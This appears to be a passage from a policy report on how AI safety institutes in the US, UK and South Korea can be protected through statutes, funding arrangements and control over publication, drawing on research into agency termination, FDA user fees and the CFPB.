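Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, instead tracked agencies from their creation. He used the US government's official manual to list the agencies that opened between 1946 and 1997, from cabinet departments down to large offices. He counted an agency as closed if the government had eliminated it and all its functions, or had changed its name, location and functions together. An agency that had only moved or been renamed counted as surviving. By the end of 1997, 251 of the 426 agencies (59 per cent) had closed, although Lewis gives the figure as 62 per cent.

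The agencies had existed for about 6,550 years in total, so on average about 3.8 per cent closed each year, more than ten times Kaufman's rate. This is partly because many of Kaufman's agencies were already well established in 1923. Lewis's figures are the better guide to a new body's risk of closure, but they may fit AI safety bodies less well, because he left out advisory commissions and research institutions and AI safety bodies do a good deal of research.

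### How much does a statute add?

Lewis found that agencies with a statute were about half as likely to close in any given year as agencies that presidents or department heads had created on their own authority. Kaufman had found no difference between the two groups.

Halving a body's yearly risk of closure makes more difference to its survival over longer periods. Suppose a body without a statute has an 8 per cent chance of closing each year. Its chance of lasting ten years is 0.92¹⁰, or about 43 per cent. With a 4 per cent yearly risk, the chance is about 66 per cent. Over twenty years the chances fall to about 19 and 44 per cent, so the body with the lower risk is more than twice as likely to survive.

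*The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis 2004) estimated how long 423 agencies survived. A statute raised an agency's chance of lasting 15 years by 10 to 15 percentage points, and its chance of lasting 50 years by 20 to 30 points. The estimates account for each agency's task, its size and whether its founders meant it to be temporary.

A rougher comparison gives a similar ranking. *Agencies by Presidential Design* (Howell and Lewis, 2002) reported that agencies created by legislation lasted 17.6 years on average, compared with 12.1 years for those created by department heads and 8.8 years for those created by executive order. All three averages are too low because many of the agencies were still open when the data ended. The American AI center belongs in the middle group, since the Commerce Department set it up at President Biden's direction.

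The obvious explanation is that a statute makes a body harder to close. The Commerce Secretary could close the current American center by administrative order, but could not do so if Congress had put the center into statute.

Lewis thought this was only part of the explanation. He argued that presidents have less control over agencies that Congress shields from them, so those agencies' policies stay closer to what Congress wants and Congress has less reason to close them. He pointed out that agencies also lasted longer if their leaders had fixed terms or the law divided their seats between the parties, although neither rule makes an agency legally harder to abolish. Agencies with fixed terms had an estimated chance of about 35 per cent of lasting fifty years, compared with 25 per cent for those without. This was the least certain of his results. He also had no measure of agencies' policies,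 so he had to assume that those of shielded agencies were closer to what Congress wanted.

All these agencies existed when the courts upheld such protections. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president can dismiss the leaders of most agencies with executive power regardless of their terms, so a fixed term probably adds less than it used to. Lewis found that boards and commissions were less durable than agencies with a single head, unless they had fixed terms and rules on party balance. A new AI agency run by a board might now have that disadvantage without the full protection of those rules.

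The selection problem also remains. Howell and Lewis found that, among agencies with their own line in the budget, those created by statute had an average initial budget of $4.1 billion, about twice that of agencies created by executive action. Lewis tried to allow for such differences by accounting for initial budgets, the year of founding and whether the president's party controlled Congress at the time. Agencies created by statute still lasted longer in each version of his analysis.

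None of those measures shows how strongly an agency's founders wanted it to last. The statute itself therefore probably has a somewhat smaller effect than he estimates, unless Congress mainly protects agencies it expects to come under attack.

### When is a body most at risk?

Agencies are most likely to be closed when their opponents take power. In the 2002 article, Lewis estimated that an agency's risk of closure was about two-thirds higher under a president from a different party than the president in office when it was created. The risk was about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress, and it more than tripled after control switched completely from one party to the other.

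The American institute met most of these conditions in January 2025. A Democratic administration had founded it without a statute, and Republicans now held the presidency and both houses of Congress. Its name and purpose later changed, but it stayed inside NIST, so it survived under Lewis's definition.

An agency's risk of being abolished also depends on its age. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, examined 398 agencies, excluding those that were explicitly temporary. They found that the risk started low, peaked about five years after an agency's creation and then mostly fell. Two of their statistical models put the peak somewhere between five and twelve years. This pattern did not fit either of two earlier expectations. One theory held that new agencies are the most fragile because they have had no time to win supporters. Theories of agency design implied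 that new agencies should be safest because the politicians who created them are still in office.

Carpenter and Lewis explained this by how politicians learn about agencies. Closing an agency is costly and hard to reverse, so politicians wait until they have seen enough to judge it. Agencies seldom fail in public, so it can take years to find out whether one is incompetent or disobedient. The pattern remained when Carpenter and Lewis accounted for changes of party, which suggests that it doesn't arise simply because an agency's original supporters lose office after a few years.

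The British and American institutes will both be five years old in November 2028, the month of the next American presidential election. If they follow the usual pattern, the years when they are most likely to be closed are still ahead, and their survival so far is weak evidence about whether they need a statute.

A protection that works early may not work later. Arjen Boin, Sanneke Kuipers and Marco Steenbergen (2010) studied independent agencies from the New Deal of the 1930s and found that the effects of design on survival changed as the agencies aged.

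### Do statutes matter less in Britain?

A British government with a secure majority can easily repeal a statute. Even so, Greasley and Hanretty, in *Credibility and agency termination under parliamentarism*, found that a change of governing party had no effect on the risk of closure for 723 arm's-length bodies between 1985 and 2008. Right-wing governments closed more bodies than left-wing ones, and heavily indebted governments closed more than others, but neither left nor right seems to have singled out bodies its opponents had created.

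Their explanation is that abolition damages a government's reputation. If ministers abolish a regulator, investors may conclude that the government's other promises are unreliable. Regulators were indeed less likely to close than bodies that represented consumers or other groups. Bodies that supplied expertise, the closest match to an AI institute, also seemed less likely to close, but the evidence for them was weaker.

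Bodies with a more substantial organisation, such as non-ministerial departments, lasted longer than advisory committees. The longer-lasting bodies often have a statute, but they also tend to have more staff and money, and the study's categories do not separate these factors. The study therefore does not directly estimate how much longer a British body lasts because it has a statute.

Oliver James and colleagues (2016) studied British executive agencies, which are more like the AI Security Institute. They sit inside ministries and usually have no statute of their own. Between 1989 and 2012, ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that got a lot of media attention. Agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to close than others, and the replacements performed no better than the agencies they replaced.

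The two British findings are compatible if any successor who wants to make a mark is a threat, including one from the same party. Andy Burnham's abolition of the science ministry, DSIT, fits this pattern because he took over from another Labour prime minister. This implies that good work may not be enough to protect the AI Security Institute, and that a statute would mainly slow down a determined minister.

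### A body can exist in law and do nothing

Survival studies count organisations, but an organisation can continue to exist after its work has stopped. It helps to ask separately whether a body still exists in law, has the same mission, keeps its staff and produces anything that others use.

Parliament passed the law creating Britain's Food Standards Agency in 1999, after a decade of food scares, but the law did not stop a later government from removing part of the agency's mission. According to Greasley and Hanretty, the coalition government elected in 2010 reportedly considered abolishing the agency, then kept it but gave ministries its work on labelling and on checking that food matches its label. When horse meat later turned up in ready meals sold as beef, the National Audit Office linked the scandal to those changes.

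In 1995 Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated American railways and road haulage, but created a new board in the Department of Transportation to carry on its remaining functions. Lewis observed that this is common, because the federal government rarely gives up a task once it has taken it on.

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) is a closer parallel to an AI safety body. Congress created it by statute in 1972 to advise its members on science and technology. It was part of the legislature, so no president could give it orders, and its governing board had six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties. By the early 1990s it had about 140 permanent staff, and it published about 750 reports in all.

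Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994 and the next year refused to fund the office beyond the cost of winding it up. It closed at the end of September 1995. Carpenter and Lewis reported that Republican leaders justified the closure as a way to save money. But many Republicans also resented the office's expansion into subjects such as health care, which they thought lay outside its original charter. The previous Democratic majority had tolerated that expansion.

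Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so the OTA still exists in law and still has a mission, but it has had no staff since it closed more than thirty years ago. The statute has preserved only the option of reopening the office, which would require just an appropriation. In 2019 a House committee proposed $6 million to restart it, but the money was dropped in negotiations with the Senate.

The government manual lists the OTA as terminated, so it counts as a closure in Lewis's data. Carpenter and Lewis thought that few bodies stayed open after budget cuts had made them useless, and they did not try to count them. Such cases may be more common among small technical bodies, where losing a dozen specialists can end the work without an announced closure.

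The American AI center is in almost the opposite position to the OTA. It has no statute, but it has staff, agreements with companies and a steady supply of models to test. However, the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments, and a statute that guaranteed only the center's existence would not lift that restriction.

### What would the American bills put into law?

Members of Congress have written three competing proposals. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill before the House Science Committee, deals only with the center. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) also covers research programmes and prize competitions. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft, is the broadest and would also set safety rules for developers.

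Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsors both House texts, argued at a hearing that it is unhealthy for each new administration to create a new agency and that the work needs continuity, MeriTalk reported. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said at the same hearing that he supported a statute. But the two could support the same law and expect different things from it, because Kratsios wanted the center to concentrate on technical standards, while Obernolte stressed its evaluations of models.

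| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Future of AI Innovation Act | Great American AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must create the center | Commerce Secretary, inside NIST, within 60 days | NIST's director, inside NIST, within 90 days | Commerce Secretary, within 60 days; not placed in NIST |
| Head of the center | Commerce appoints; no fixed term | No separate head specified | Commerce appoints; no fixed term |
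| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Public or voluntarily provided information | Public or voluntarily provided information, plus audit reports |
| Publishing evaluations | The director may publish | No duty to publish | No duty to publish individual evaluations |
| Place in White House policymaking | Guaranteed a place in AI policy processes | None | Guaranteed a place in AI policy processes |
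| End date | Five years after enactment | None in the center's section | Three years after enactment |
| Stage reached | Passed committee, June 2026 | Introduced, February 2026 | Discussion draft, June 2026 |

Under all three texts, an official "shall" establish the center, so a Commerce Secretary who closed it would break the law, which is not the case today. But none of the texts sets a minimum number of staff or tests. A hostile secretary could keep a director and a few employees, evaluate an occasional model and still claim to comply.

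The texts do nothing to prevent another case like Collin Burns's. The two House texts require the Commerce Department to appoint a director within three months, but they don't set a fixed term, limit the director's dismissal or require Senate confirmation.

The center was absent from the export-control decision of June 2026. The most relevant clause, which appears in both House texts, would require the White House to include the center's director in any interagency process it convened on AI policy, and would let the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council. This would help if officials made such decisions in formal meetings. In June, the important contacts seem to have been between individual cabinet members, White House staff and companies, and the clause would not obviously cover those.

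Confidentiality rules may encourage companies to share more with the center, but they could make it less useful by limiting what other officials can do with the information. The two House texts bar any level of government from using information that a company shares with the center to regulate the activity concerned. The Senate bill goes further and restricts confidential material to the company and the center. On a strict reading, the center could not give an intelligence agency confidential data showing that a model could help someone make a weapon.

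The end dates in the House texts would weaken the main protection a statute provides. A body with a statute normally survives when Congress cannot agree, because ending it takes a new law. With a sunset clause, its legal basis expires unless Congress agrees to renew it. If Congress passed these texts in early 2027, the three-year version would expire in 2030 and the five-year version in 2032. The center would then be six or eight years old, within the age range where the risk of termination is highest in Carpenter and Lewis's models.

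If the statute expired, the Commerce Department could still keep the center going by executive decision, as it does now. But the director would lose a guaranteed place in policymaking, and the special confidentiality rules would lapse. The prospect of losing those rules might make companies reluctant to share anything in the final year before expiry.

The size of the draft Great American AI Act is a further difficulty. It gives the center 27 duties, from licensing private auditors to compiling a list of occupations that need more training. As Roll Call noted, it would also override many state AI laws, so legislators who want to keep those laws have a reason to vote against a center they otherwise support.

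The committee's narrower bill has advanced most easily. Members approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026, after Obernolte withdrew an amendment to lift its cap on specially paid technical experts. The American Institute of Physics's tracking page, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists no action after that vote. The Senate bill has sponsors from both parties. They presented it as consistent with President Trump's AI plan in *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026), published by Senator Todd Young's office.

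None of the three had become law by early December 2026. Unfinished bills lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### South Korea's permissive statute

South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024, a month before the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act. Article 12 of the Act allows the science minister to operate an AI safety institute and lists its tasks, including analysing risks, developing evaluation methods and cooperating with other countries.

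Under Article 12, the Korean minister "may" operate the institute, whereas the American bills would require an official to create one. The minister could therefore apparently stop running it without asking the Assembly to repeal anything. But Article 12 has no end date, so the institute does not face a renewal vote.

The AI Basic Act also requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce their risks, and the Korean institute supports that process. Abolishing the institute would leave the ministry without help in applying its own rules, and this dependence may protect the institute better than the wording of Article 12. The act has been in force for less than a year and has not been through a change of government, so it is too early to tell whether it does.

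### The case against legislating early

The main objection to an early statute is that legislators may fix a body's mandate before anyone understands the risks. The British taskforce of 2023 changed its purpose within months, which a statute would have made harder.

Details in the American texts can quickly become outdated. The draft Great American AI Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models will fall outside the definition until Congress changes it. The committee's bill names seven kinds of security threat, along with cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but it omits loss of control, which was one of the British institute's original subjects. The director could still study it under the bill's general clauses, but a superior who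 disliked the work could more easily argue that Congress had not asked for it.

A government can also build the body first and legislate once it works. President Kennedy created the Peace Corps by executive order in 1961, after Congress had failed to act on the idea. Howell and Lewis recount that by the time Congress considered a statute, the Corps had 362 employees in Washington and 600 volunteers in eight countries, and ending it had become politically difficult. Congress passed the statute within the year. The American AI center has been operating for three years, so the argument for waiting to legislate is weaker than it was in 2023.

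Delay is also risky because a body without a statute depends on each new administration's goodwill. Legislators can make acting early less risky by making the body's existence and basic duties permanent and leaving technical definitions to its staff. The committee's bill does part of this by giving the director 180 days to define which AI systems the center covers and allowing updates later. But a director under political pressure could use the same flexibility to narrow the definition until the center had little left to test.

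## How does the source of money change what a body does?

In 1995 Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment by defunding it, without repealing its statute. Whoever controls a body's money can also influence it less drastically, by funding some kinds of work and not others. The AI safety bodies are all publicly funded, but other agencies charge the companies they oversee, and a few receive money that no legislature votes on each year.

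| Source of money | Who can cut it | How fast | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | The legislature, or an executive that holds back spending | Within a year | Results that legislators notice before the next vote |
| Multi-year settlement | The finance ministry or the host department | At the next spending review, or sooner if the department moves money | Longer projects and good relations with the host |
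| Fees for service | Customers, by not applying; the legislature, when the fee law expires | Within months if applying is voluntary | Quick reviews that customers want to buy |
| Levy | Firms, by suing or leaving; the legislature, by changing the rate | At the next bill | Keeping the largest payers content |
| Self-funding outside the annual budget | The body's own head; the legislature, by passing a new law | A few months for the head; as long as a bill takes for the legislature | The priorities of whoever appoints the head |

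A testing body recovers slowly from budget cuts because its specialists are hard to replace. If a body of 100 specialists loses 40 in a year of low funding and can then add only 20 a year, it needs two more years to recover, even if its full budget returns immediately. A steady budget may therefore pay for more testing than a fluctuating budget with the same average.

### The American center's yearly vote

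Some of the center's early money came from a fund for replacing old government computer systems. In July 2024 the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal property and contracts, announced in *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) that the fund would give the Commerce Department $10 million for the institute. The GSA argued that federal agencies had no standard way to check AI systems before using them, and that a central testing service would save the government billions.

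The award was broad enough to cover research and tests of models and safeguards. But the fund exists to improve government technology, so a center that wanted a second loan would have a reason to put tests that help agencies buy software ahead of tests for dangerous capabilities.

The fund was also unreliable. MeriTalk reported that the fund's legal authority lapsed in December 2025 for the first time since 2017, which froze nearly $200 million for technology projects. The next spending package gave the fund $5 million.

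For fiscal 2026, Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the center, according to Roll Call, and up to $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement as a whole, according to ARI, an AI policy advocacy group. Congress set no minimum for the center, so the Commerce Department could spend less than $10 million on it without breaking that instruction. With half of the loan, the center has about $15 million this year.

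NIST, which houses the center, has been under more pressure than the center itself. The administration proposed cutting NIST's research and standards work by $150 million for 2026. Congress refused and gave NIST $1.847 billion in total, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. For 2027, the president proposed cutting the whole Commerce Department's budget by 12.4 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*.

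The Senate's 2027 bill would provide a total of $81.1 billion for commerce, justice and science, about $6 billion more than the president requested. The *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists AI among the fields in which the committee supports research at NIST and two other science agencies. But an $81.1 billion total is a poor guide to the future of a $10 million unit.

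Congress had not agreed on a final bill by late November, and the stopgap law that keeps agencies running expires on 11 December 2026. Such laws usually hold agencies to the previous year's spending rate and rule out new programmes, so the center can't safely hire for a larger budget until Congress passes one.

An appropriation also doesn't guarantee that the executive will spend the money. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* described growing concern in Congress about agencies that delay, redirect or fail to spend the money Congress gave them. In August 2025, President Trump told Congress that he would not spend $4.9 billion of foreign aid. The fiscal year was so close to its end that the authority to spend the money would expire before Congress had to respond.

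Members of Congress have proposed authorising more money for the center. The House Science Committee's bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, and the draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

Jay Obernolte, who sponsors both House texts, called $20 million "insufficient" for the center's responsibilities at the committee's June meeting. He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. Transformer reported that House rules limited the bill to $20 million, a ceiling that the Appropriations Committee sets. The Science Committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill. Obernolte conceded that nobody yet knew exactly how much the center needed.

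Giving a body many duties and little money shifts control to whoever decides which duties to neglect. With a budget of $20 million, the center's director and the Commerce Department, which oversees the director, would make that decision. They could postpone the least welcome tests and truthfully blame the budget.

Companies can also influence a body funded entirely by taxes. ARI organised a letter asking Congress to give NIST more money, and AI companies were among the two dozen signatories. A small agency that values such support before each funding vote has some reason to avoid losing it.

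### The British settlement and the extra £120 million

The British government plans several years of spending at once. In June 2025 it set aside £240 million for the AI Security Institute, out of £2 billion for its AI action plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. That October the science ministry, DSIT (2025), published the institute's yearly amounts, which were £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million for each of the next four years.

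Many comparisons with the American center use £66 million, which is last year's figure. The plan for the current year was 9 per cent lower. DSIT described the money as enough to maintain current operations. If prices rise by 2 per cent a year, the £60 million for 2029–30 will be worth about £56.5 million in 2026–27 prices, while there will presumably be more models to test, and more capable ones.

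The settlement was DSIT's first multi-year research budget since 2022. The Campaign for Science and Engineering's *Analysis of DSIT R&D budget allocations* (2025) welcomed it because research bodies could plan further ahead. A tester that knows its budget for four years can spend two years developing test methods, or sign a longer contract for computing power.

DSIT still kept a good deal of control. It called the figures a guide, and said it might move money between years and "deprioritise investment that is not delivering the outcomes expected". It did not say who would judge the institute's results. A minister could probably have cut the institute's share without a separate vote in Parliament, so the settlement protected the institute more from the yearly bargaining between ministries and the Treasury than from its own ministry.

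Prime Minister Burnham abolished that ministry less than four months into the four years. The Treasury described the institute's next grant as additional, so the institute seems to have kept its money.

That grant was £120 million. The figure comes from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, four days before the Budget. Press reports repeated it in late October, including Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which converted it to $161 million. The Treasury wrote that the money would pay for testing new systems, research and technical standards, but did not specify the years it would cover.

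The missing dates make a large difference to the institute's annual budget. If the £120 million covers the three years from 2027–28, it adds £40 million a year and raises the budget by two-thirds, from £60 million to £100 million. If it covers six years, it adds £20 million a year, and half of the money falls after the present settlement ends. Adding the whole £120 million to one year's £60 million would greatly overstate the budget.

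The increase followed security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models, which had raised public concern about AI. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reports that it was part of a package of more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology companies. Ministers can thus quickly raise or cut a multi-year settlement when they care enough. The public finances are tight, and the government plans another spending review.

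Elsewhere the sums are smaller. Canada's five-year commitment, for example, works out at C$10 million a year.

The same British package will give a new AI Biosecurity Lab £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The lab will use AI to detect biological threats, so it will not be judging its donors' products. But if a testing institute relied on similar credits, a company could end them after an unfavourable report without needing a lawsuit or a friendly legislator, unless a contract prevented it.

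### What drug companies bought with their fees

An agency that charges for each review depends on its customers for income. The best-studied example is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs. By the late 1980s it had too few reviewers, and decisions on new drugs often took two years or more. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge companies for each application and reserved the money for drug review. The fee for a typical new drug is now more than $4 million.

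In return, the FDA accepted a goal of deciding 90 per cent of standard applications within twelve months, later ten, and 90 per cent of priority applications within six. It can meet a deadline by refusing approval or asking for more evidence, and a drug is not approved automatically if the deadline passes.

The law that lets the FDA charge drug companies fees expires every five years, and the agency negotiates new review deadlines with the companies before Congress votes on renewal. The fees now pay for roughly two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs. If the FDA missed its deadlines, it would have to bargain with the companies over its own reviewers' jobs.

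In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that FDA approvals bunched in the weeks before these deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times. They also had 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label.

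Safety withdrawals are rare, so these estimates are imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8, so the effect could be small or very large. Even if difficult drugs take longer to review, that alone would not explain the result, because the comparison group included drugs approved after their deadlines, which had taken longer still.

Three FDA officials, Clark Nardinelli, Michael Lanthier and Robert Temple, replied in the same journal that the differences were no longer statistically significant after they corrected errors in the data. Carpenter's team defended its conclusion. In 2012 Carpenter and other colleagues published a fuller analysis in the *American Journal of Political Science*, where they again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. The effect is therefore probably real, but the original figure of 5.5 is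 an unreliable estimate of its size.

The fee law may still have done more good than harm. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access to new drugs had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs later withdrawn had caused the loss of at most about 56,000 years of life.

The FDA could have sped up its reviews without industry money. In a 2003 study in *Health Affairs*, Carpenter and colleagues found that the agency reviewed drugs faster when it had more staff, and that the source of the funding mattered much less. Congress could have hired the same reviewers with tax money and imposed no deadlines, or imposed deadlines without charging fees.

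Fees have had a more direct effect on decisions at the US patent office, which has been funded almost entirely by them since 1991. Much of its income comes from fees that owners pay only once a patent is granted, to receive it and keep it in force. Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman reported in the *Vanderbilt Law Review* in 2013 that the office had become more inclined to grant the kinds of patent that earn it the most. An AI body that charged for issuing safety certificates would have a similar reason to be lenient, so it should charge the same whether a model passes or fails.

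While testing is voluntary, even a neutral fee would give a body good reason to please the developers that submit the most models. Suppose a body needs $30 million a year and charges $2 million for each of 15 tests. If two developers that submit four models each stop submitting them, its income falls to $14 million.

The lesson about deadlines already applies to AI testers, although nobody charges a fee, because the American center may get no more than 30 days with a new model. An FDA reviewer who runs out of time can refuse approval, but the center cannot block a release. If its testers run out of time, the developer can go ahead with less information about the risks.

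### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's escape from the annual budget

In 2010 Congress tried to protect the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees mortgages, credit cards and other consumer loans, from yearly budget fights. Its founders expected banks to lobby against its funding, so they let its director draw money from the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, which earns its own income. Each quarter the director requests what the bureau reasonably needs, up to a yearly limit, which was 12 per cent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for later cost increases.

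Trade associations of payday lenders, which make short-term loans at high interest, argued that this funding arrangement was unconstitutional because only Congress may appropriate public money. An appeals court agreed in 2022, but the Supreme Court rejected the argument by seven votes to two in May 2024. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation is simply a law that authorises spending from a specified source for specified purposes, and that it does not have to expire after a year.

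The ruling suggests that Congress could lawfully give an AI body permanent funding too. Justice Samuel Alito dissented, arguing that the bureau's funding arrangement let it escape the control over spending that the Constitution gives to elected legislators.

Within a year, the bureau's funding proved less secure than the ruling had implied. In February 2025 Russell Vought, President Trump's budget director, also became the bureau's acting director. He told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter because it had more than $700 million in hand. The law protected the bureau's funding from cuts by legislators, but its founders had not planned for a director who would request none.

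Congress cut the limit that July from 12 per cent to 6.5 per cent. It did this in a large budget bill that the Senate could pass with a simple majority, so the bureau's supporters could not block the cut.

The third threat came in November 2025, when government lawyers argued that the bureau could draw only on the Federal Reserve's profits, and that the Federal Reserve had none because its interest costs had exceeded its income since 2022. A federal judge rejected this reading at the end of December, and in January 2026 Vought requested $145 million.

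An AI body with similar funding would be just as vulnerable to a hostile director, and after *Trump v. Slaughter* a president can usually choose one. Congress could reduce that risk by fixing the amount in the statute and requiring the transfer to happen without a request, though a later Congress could still lower the amount.

Permanent funding also has a drawback when the body performs badly. A yearly budget vote gives legislators a regular chance to ask what a testing body has found and why it missed something. Without that vote, they would have to get those answers through hearings and reporting duties that the director may take less seriously.

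### A $100 million levy on five developers

Advanced AI has few large developers, so under a levy one of them could end up paying much of the bill for oversight. The argument for a levy is that it is fair for the companies that create a risk to pay for its oversight.

Suppose a government raises $100 million a year for an AI testing body from five developers, in proportion to their income from AI models. The largest pays $40 million, and the others pay $20 million, $15 million, $15 million and $10 million. The law might let the body bill developers at a fixed rate or recover a fixed total from them. Or it could fix the rate, have the treasury collect the levy, and guarantee the body $100 million however much the levy raises.

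| What the largest developer does | Body bills at a fixed rate | Body bills for a fixed total | Treasury collects; body gets a guaranteed sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sues and withholds payment | Body has $60m | Body has $60m until it can bill the others | Body has $100m; the treasury carries any gap |
| Leaves the market | Body has $60m | Body has $100m; the others pay two-thirds more | Body has $100m; the treasury loses $40m a year |

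When the body collects its own money, the largest developer can seriously damage it with a weak legal case, without ever mentioning the test results it dislikes. If salaries and computing contracts cost $75 million a year, the body must immediately cut $15 million. A two-year case would hold back $80 million.

If the levy must raise a fixed total, the body keeps its income when a developer leaves, but the remaining developers have to pay more. If the largest developer left, the second-largest developer's bill would rise from $20 million to about $33 million. If the second-largest left too, the remaining three would have to pay two and a half times their original bills. Each departure would give the remaining developers a stronger reason to fight the levy.

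When the treasury collects the tax, any dispute over it is between the developer and the tax authority. American law bars most lawsuits to stop the collection of a tax, so the developer would usually have to pay first and sue for a refund. If it won, the treasury would pay the refund and the testing body would keep its full budget. Nobody at the testing body could offer a cooperative developer a lower rate or threaten an uncooperative one with a higher one.

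This design needs the guaranteed sum, because if the treasury passed on only what it collected, the body would still lose $40 million when the largest developer left. With the guarantee, the body depends on the legislature instead of its largest payer, and a later government could lower the sum. If developers' incomes doubled, the levy would raise $200 million, but the body would still get $100 million and the treasury would keep the rest, even though the body might have twice as many models to test. Legislators could link the sum to the levy's long-term growth without cutting it every time the levy fell.

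The US Office of Thrift Supervision illustrates the risk of relying on large payers. It oversaw savings banks and was funded by fees from the banks it examined, some of which could switch regulators by changing their legal status. A Senate investigation found that Washington Mutual had provided 12 to 15 per cent of the office's revenue. The office's examiners repeatedly criticised the bank's mortgage lending, but their superiors took little action before it collapsed in 2008. Congress then abolished the office. Its leaders also believed in light regulation, so the fees may not have been the main cause of the inaction. But a body that relied on one developer for 40 per cent of its income would be far more exposed to the same risk.

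A government that still wanted the body to collect the levy could cap each developer's share. At a cap of 25 per cent, the four smaller developers in the example would each pay a quarter more, even though they had built less. A reserve would be fairer, but if the body saved $10 million a year, it would need four years to save enough to replace one year's payment from its largest payer.

Small and medium-sized countries face another obstacle to an AI levy, because most of the largest payers would be foreign. Canada dropped its tax on large technology companies in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. A British AI levy would fall mainly on American developers, which could ask the US government to oppose it and would not have to sue or leave Britain.

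## To whom should the body answer, and who decides what it publishes?

Funding a safety body's tests does not determine who sees the results. In June 2026, White House officials told the American center to stop publishing its assessments of AI models, but the center kept its staff and funding and continued testing.

When people say that a body "answers to" a minister or president, they run together four powers that different people can hold:

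- appointing and dismissing the head;
- setting the work programme, which determines what the body examines and what it leaves alone;
- clearing publications, which means approving, changing or blocking them;
- receiving findings first, which gives the recipient time to fix a problem, prepare a reply or bury the result.

Whoever can dismiss the body's head tends to gain influence over the other powers too, because a head who wants to keep the job will avoid unwelcome work. But a government can also take over one power and leave the others where they are. In June the White House took control of the center's publications, while the Commerce Secretary formally kept the other three powers.

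### How the White House stopped the center's reports

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, made the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, responsible for the classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, noted in a letter to the White House that the order also let the NSA director decide when to share those assessments with developers and researchers. NIST says the center's official mission is to lead unclassified evaluations, so its results are easier to publish than the NSA's.

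A week later the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had directed the center to pause its public reports while the administration put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised the Journal's story. Cairncross works in the White House, outside the center's chain of command, which runs through NIST to the Commerce Secretary.

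The instruction came amid fears that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The White House did not publicly cite those fears as its reason. A spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

National security is a believable reason for withholding some results, but officials were also competing over who should review models. Some thought the order gave a new group the work the center was already doing. The published accounts do not show which motive mattered more.

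The halt was narrower than some later reports suggested. The Associated Press wrote in November that the center had "stopped publishing its research". But the center released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 17 July (CAISI, 2026), and another of a second Chinese model six days later. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by Anthropic, dates a third assessment to 17 September. The center also continued to publish guidance. In November, NIST invited comments on a draft about measuring uplift, the extra ability that AI gives a person attempting a task (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

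All the model assessments on NIST's list since the halt are of Chinese models. The list does not show how much the halt changed, because the evaluations the center published in September 2025 and May 2026 were also of Chinese models, from DeepSeek. In late 2024, under President Biden, the center and the British institute published joint pre-release tests of American models.

The second July assessment, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), illustrates what the public still learns about American models. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, the Chinese model reached step 17 on average, while "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" reached 28.5. The testers did not name the American models in the comparison. They had also switched off those models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so readers could not learn how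 well the safeguards worked.

### What Congress and the public could find out

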